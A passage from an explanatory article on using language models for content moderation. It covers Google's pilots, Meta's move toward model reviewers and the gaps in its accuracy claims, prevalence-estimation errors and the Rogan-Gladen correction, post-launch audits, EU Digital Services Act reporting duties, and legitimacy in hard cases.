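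Google then ran two pilots on a live queue of user reports, again only in English. About 90% of the reports concerned permitted content. In the first pilot, the model labelled 2,700 items over 30 days without affecting any decision. Thomas and colleagues estimated that it could have cut the number of items needing human review by 41.5% while still sending reviewers 95.1% of violations. It would have cleared about 1,120 items, including roughly 13 violations, and violations would have made up about 16% of the reviewers' queue instead of 10%.

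In the second pilot, the model highlighted the words that seemed to break a policy. Reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in review time. However, the reviewers were volunteers, and the researchers compared two weeks with highlights to the two weeks before, without a concurrent control group, so practice or a change in the reported content could explain part of the gain. Highlights can also lead reviewers to agree with the model when it is wrong, a risk the paper acknowledges.

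### Meta's move to model reviewers

Meta has gone much further in letting models decide. In May 2025, the American public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that Meta was using language models to screen some posts out of human review when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. This left reviewers more time for likely violations.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced models "over the next few years" and rely less on outside companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied reviewers. The models would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

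According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the model only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. In early tests, models found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with an error rate over 60% lower. Meta also reported that a model stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but did not say how many legitimate messages the model blocked.

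*Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 25 June 2026 that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of review for certain content formats by the end of the year. The target covers only some formats, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the slower timetable in the March announcement.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the dispute about Meta's motives. The newspaper's informants said that the company mainly wanted to help pay for its investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said that the models improved quality. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta also rejected. One insider said that the models still removed or hid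 harmless posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that more employees spoke to the Guardian in November. They said the models often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said users found it harder than before to get such mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

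The employees' accounts can't show how common wrongful removals are, but they are compatible with Meta's average. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language. A model that makes 25% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that account for 80% of posts, and 35% more in the rest, would make 13% fewer overall, but users who write in those other languages would be worse off.

### What Meta's figures leave out

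Meta's statement omits most of what a reader would need to interpret the comparison:

| Not stated | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who set the reference labels | heise online reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If similar decisions served as reference labels, the models would score well even where they had learned the reviewers' errors |
| The human baseline | "Humans" could mean one contractor working at speed, a majority vote or the experienced reviewers Meta mentions elsewhere |
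| The languages | An average dominated by English could hide poor results elsewhere |
| The policies and the choice of posts | Good results on spam could outweigh bad ones on hate speech, and clear cases could outweigh hard ones |
| The model | The Financial Times had already reported the same two figures in June, when Meta was moving staff from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark |
| The margin of error | Without it, readers can't tell whether a 10% difference could be due to chance |

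It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Suppose a sample contains 1,200 violations. People find 900 of them and wrongly remove 100 permitted posts, while the models find 10% more violations, or 990. The number of wrongful removals then depends on what fell by 13% (the figures are invented):

| What fell by 13% | Wrongful removals by people | Wrongful removals by the models |
|---|---:|---:|
| The number of wrongful removals | 100 | 87 |
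| The share of removals that were wrong | 100 | 94 |
| Wrongful removals and missed violations combined | 100 | 138 |

In the last row, people make 400 mistakes and the models make 348. Only 210 of the models' mistakes are missed violations, and the other 138 are wrongful removals. Meta's phrase, "when enforcing against violating content", seems to suggest one of the first two readings but doesn't establish which reading Meta meant. Even if the rate of wrongful removals did fall by 13%, a model that reviewed twice as many posts as people had would make 74% more wrongful removals.

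The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it is better placed than most to ask for the missing details. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists likely benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data, and risks, such as bias, invented facts, and poor understanding of sarcasm and coded language. The Board has called for independent oversight during the transition and for data that would let outsiders assess performance. Until Meta publishes such data, outsiders can't check the 13% and 10% figures. The Board is also preparing guidance for the whole industry.

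### Why high accuracy isn't enough for rare violations

Suppose a model labels 100,000 posts, of which 100 are violations. It finds 90% of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the permitted posts:

| | Violations | Permitted posts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Model: violation** | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| **Model: permitted** | 10 | 99,800 | 99,810 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

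The model is right 99.89% of the time, but more than half of its flags are wrong. If the platform uses the labels to estimate prevalence, it will report 0.19% when the true figure is 0.10%, an overstatement of about 90%. Dobi and colleagues give this example to explain why Pinterest watches false positives so closely. Their general formula is:

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. With the same model, the size and direction of the error depend on how common violations are:

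| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | +90% |
| 1% | 1.00% | About 0 |
| 10% | 9.09% | −9% |

At 1%, the missed violations and false positives happen to cancel out, but at 0.1% there are too few missed violations to offset the false positives. Better recall would make the estimate slightly worse, because the model would find the other 10 violations and still wrongly flag 100 posts. Halving the false positive rate would reduce the overstatement to about 40%.

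### Correcting the estimate

A platform that knows the model's error rates can solve the formula for the true prevalence. This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which its authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%.

The correction works badly if the estimated error rates are wrong. If the true false positive rate were 0.10% and an audit estimated it at 0.12%, the corrected prevalence would be about 22% too low, and if the audit estimated it at 0.2%, the corrected prevalence would be negative. Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough would take about 96,000 human labels, as many as measuring the prevalence directly, so the correction saves work only if the platform can reuse the error rates for many days.

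A cheaper method is to have people check only the posts that the model flagged. In the example, they would review 190 posts and find 90 real violations. Dividing 90 by the model's recall of 0.9 gives the correct total of 100. The platform still needs an estimate of recall, but an error in it distorts the total less. If the true recall were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the estimated total would be about 11% too low.

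Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the example, the false positive rate is more than half the measured prevalence.

Dobi and colleagues add that the audited posts should be sampled in the same way as the posts used to estimate prevalence. Pinterest measures the share of *views* that go to violations, so one mistake on a popular post counts for more than many mistakes on rarely seen posts. If the model does worse on popular posts, correcting the estimate with error rates from an ordinary golden set will give the wrong result.

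The correction fixes the prevalence estimate but not the individual labels. That is enough for Pinterest's statistics. But in the example, a platform that removed posts based on the model's decisions would still have wrongly removed 100 posts, even if it reported the prevalence perfectly.

### Checks after launch

A model that passed its tests before launch can get worse afterwards. Its supplier may update it, people may start using new slang, and users may hide a violation in a long, otherwise innocent text to evade it. In the Google study, accuracy was lower for longer comments.

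**Random human audits.** Reviewers should label a random sample of the posts the model has judged, without seeing its decisions. Removed and permitted posts need separate samples. If 10% of removals are wrong, an audit of 1,000 removals will measure that rate to within about two percentage points. Missed violations are much harder to find. In the example above, an audit of 10,000 permitted posts would probably find only one. The platform can find more by sampling risky posts more heavily, as Pinterest does for its prevalence estimates.

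A sudden rise in violations also needs checking before anyone acts on it. When Pinterest's figures trigger an alert, the company reruns the labelling on the same posts and sends experts the flagged posts that most affect the estimate. If a model error caused the alert, Pinterest corrects the figures for the affected days.

**Fixed and refreshed golden sets.** A platform should regularly score the model on a golden set that stays the same and on one refreshed with recent posts. If the score on the fixed set falls, the model or its instructions have probably changed. If the score falls only on the recent posts, the content has changed or the new posts are harder. As before launch, engineers should not use either set to tune prompts.

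Pinterest uses a fixed version of a model when the supplier allows it, and tests every update against the golden set. Meta's change from Gemini to Muse Spark calls for a complete retest, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. The new model can first label live posts without acting on them, as Google's model did in its first pilot.

Changing one policy can also affect how accurately a model applies rules that nobody edited. When Thomas and colleagues put four policies into one prompt instead of giving each its own, the larger PaLM 2 model's accuracy fell by 2 to 14 percentage points. It fell most for the policy at the end of the prompt. Newer models handle long instructions better, but a platform that adds a clause should still retest every policy in the same prompt.

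**Results by language.** Meta's models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Previously, coverage was about 80 languages. Coverage means only that the model can label posts in a language, so the platform has to measure accuracy separately. If accuracy is around 90%, measuring it to within three percentage points takes about 380 posts per language. For 80 languages, reviewers who know each language and its slang would have to check roughly 30,000 posts. If a platform has dismissed those reviewers and replaced them with a model, it may no longer be able to check the model's accuracy.

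Appeals reveal mistakes that audits miss, but the share of removals reversed on appeal is a poor estimate of the error rate. Suppose a model removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 60% of those appeals succeed, the platform reverses 120 removals. Counting only those would give an error rate of 1.2% instead of 10%. Making appeals harder would lower the figure further. Thomas and colleagues recommend never sending an appeal back to the model that made the decision, since it would probably repeat its mistake.

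### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish some of this information. Under Article 15, companies that moderate content, except small businesses, must report at least once a year on their use of automated tools, including the tools' purposes, safeguards, "indicators of the accuracy" and possible rate of error. They must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed as a result.

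Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. Article 42 requires them to report the accuracy indicators and the staff assigned to moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Measuring accuracy to within three percentage points in each language would take about 9,200 audited posts in total, or more if the platform reports each policy separately.

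These duties address one of the main gaps in Meta's public claim, the lack of results by language. But the Act doesn't define accuracy or specify who should set the reference labels. It also requires accuracy figures only for automated tools, so readers may learn a model's error rate but not whether people would have done better. The figures would be much more useful if platforms also published how they chose the posts, who labelled them and how a single human reviewer scored on the same sample.

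The Act also gives rights to individual users in the EU. A platform that removes a post must generally tell the user why and whether it used automated tools to decide. If the user complains about the decision, the platform can't rely solely on automated tools to settle the complaint.

### Reasons and participation in hard cases

*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that the main goal for model raters should be legitimacy rather than accuracy. A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it. Platforms have to meet this standard because they restrict what people can say, though nobody elected them and no constitution gives them that power.

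When a post clearly breaks a rule or clearly doesn't, users can reasonably expect a correct, fast and open decision. Hard cases involve complicated facts or conflicting values, and people from different cultures may reasonably disagree about them. According to the paper, there may be no agreed answer in these cases against which to measure accuracy. Legitimacy then depends on whether the platform gives good reasons and lets users take part in the process.

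The paper concludes that models would be most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users present their side. It considers improving accuracy a less promising use, partly because language models were slower and more expensive than older classifiers. That objection has weakened since 2024, as the savings at Pinterest suggest, but the argument about hard cases does not depend on cost.

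Accuracy still matters in this scheme because the model has to recognise which cases are hard. If it confidently treats a disputed joke as a clear violation, the platform quickly removes the post and the user doesn't get the hearing they should have had. To measure this, a platform can take the posts its experts marked as contested in the golden set and count how many the model escalates to a person. A model that escalates few of them is unsuited to deciding which users get a hearing, even if its overall accuracy is high.

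Explanations need testing too, because a model can write a convincing paragraph that has little to do with why it chose the label. An explanation is more useful if it names the policy clause and the words that broke it, because the user can then point out that the words were a quotation or that the clause has an exception. Scammers will also use any chance to argue their case, which is a good reason to offer a fuller hearing mainly in hard cases.

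The user who reshared the Goebbels quotation in 2020 could have explained what they meant if Facebook had asked before removing the post. But asking would have helped only if Facebook had let reviewers consider the answer.
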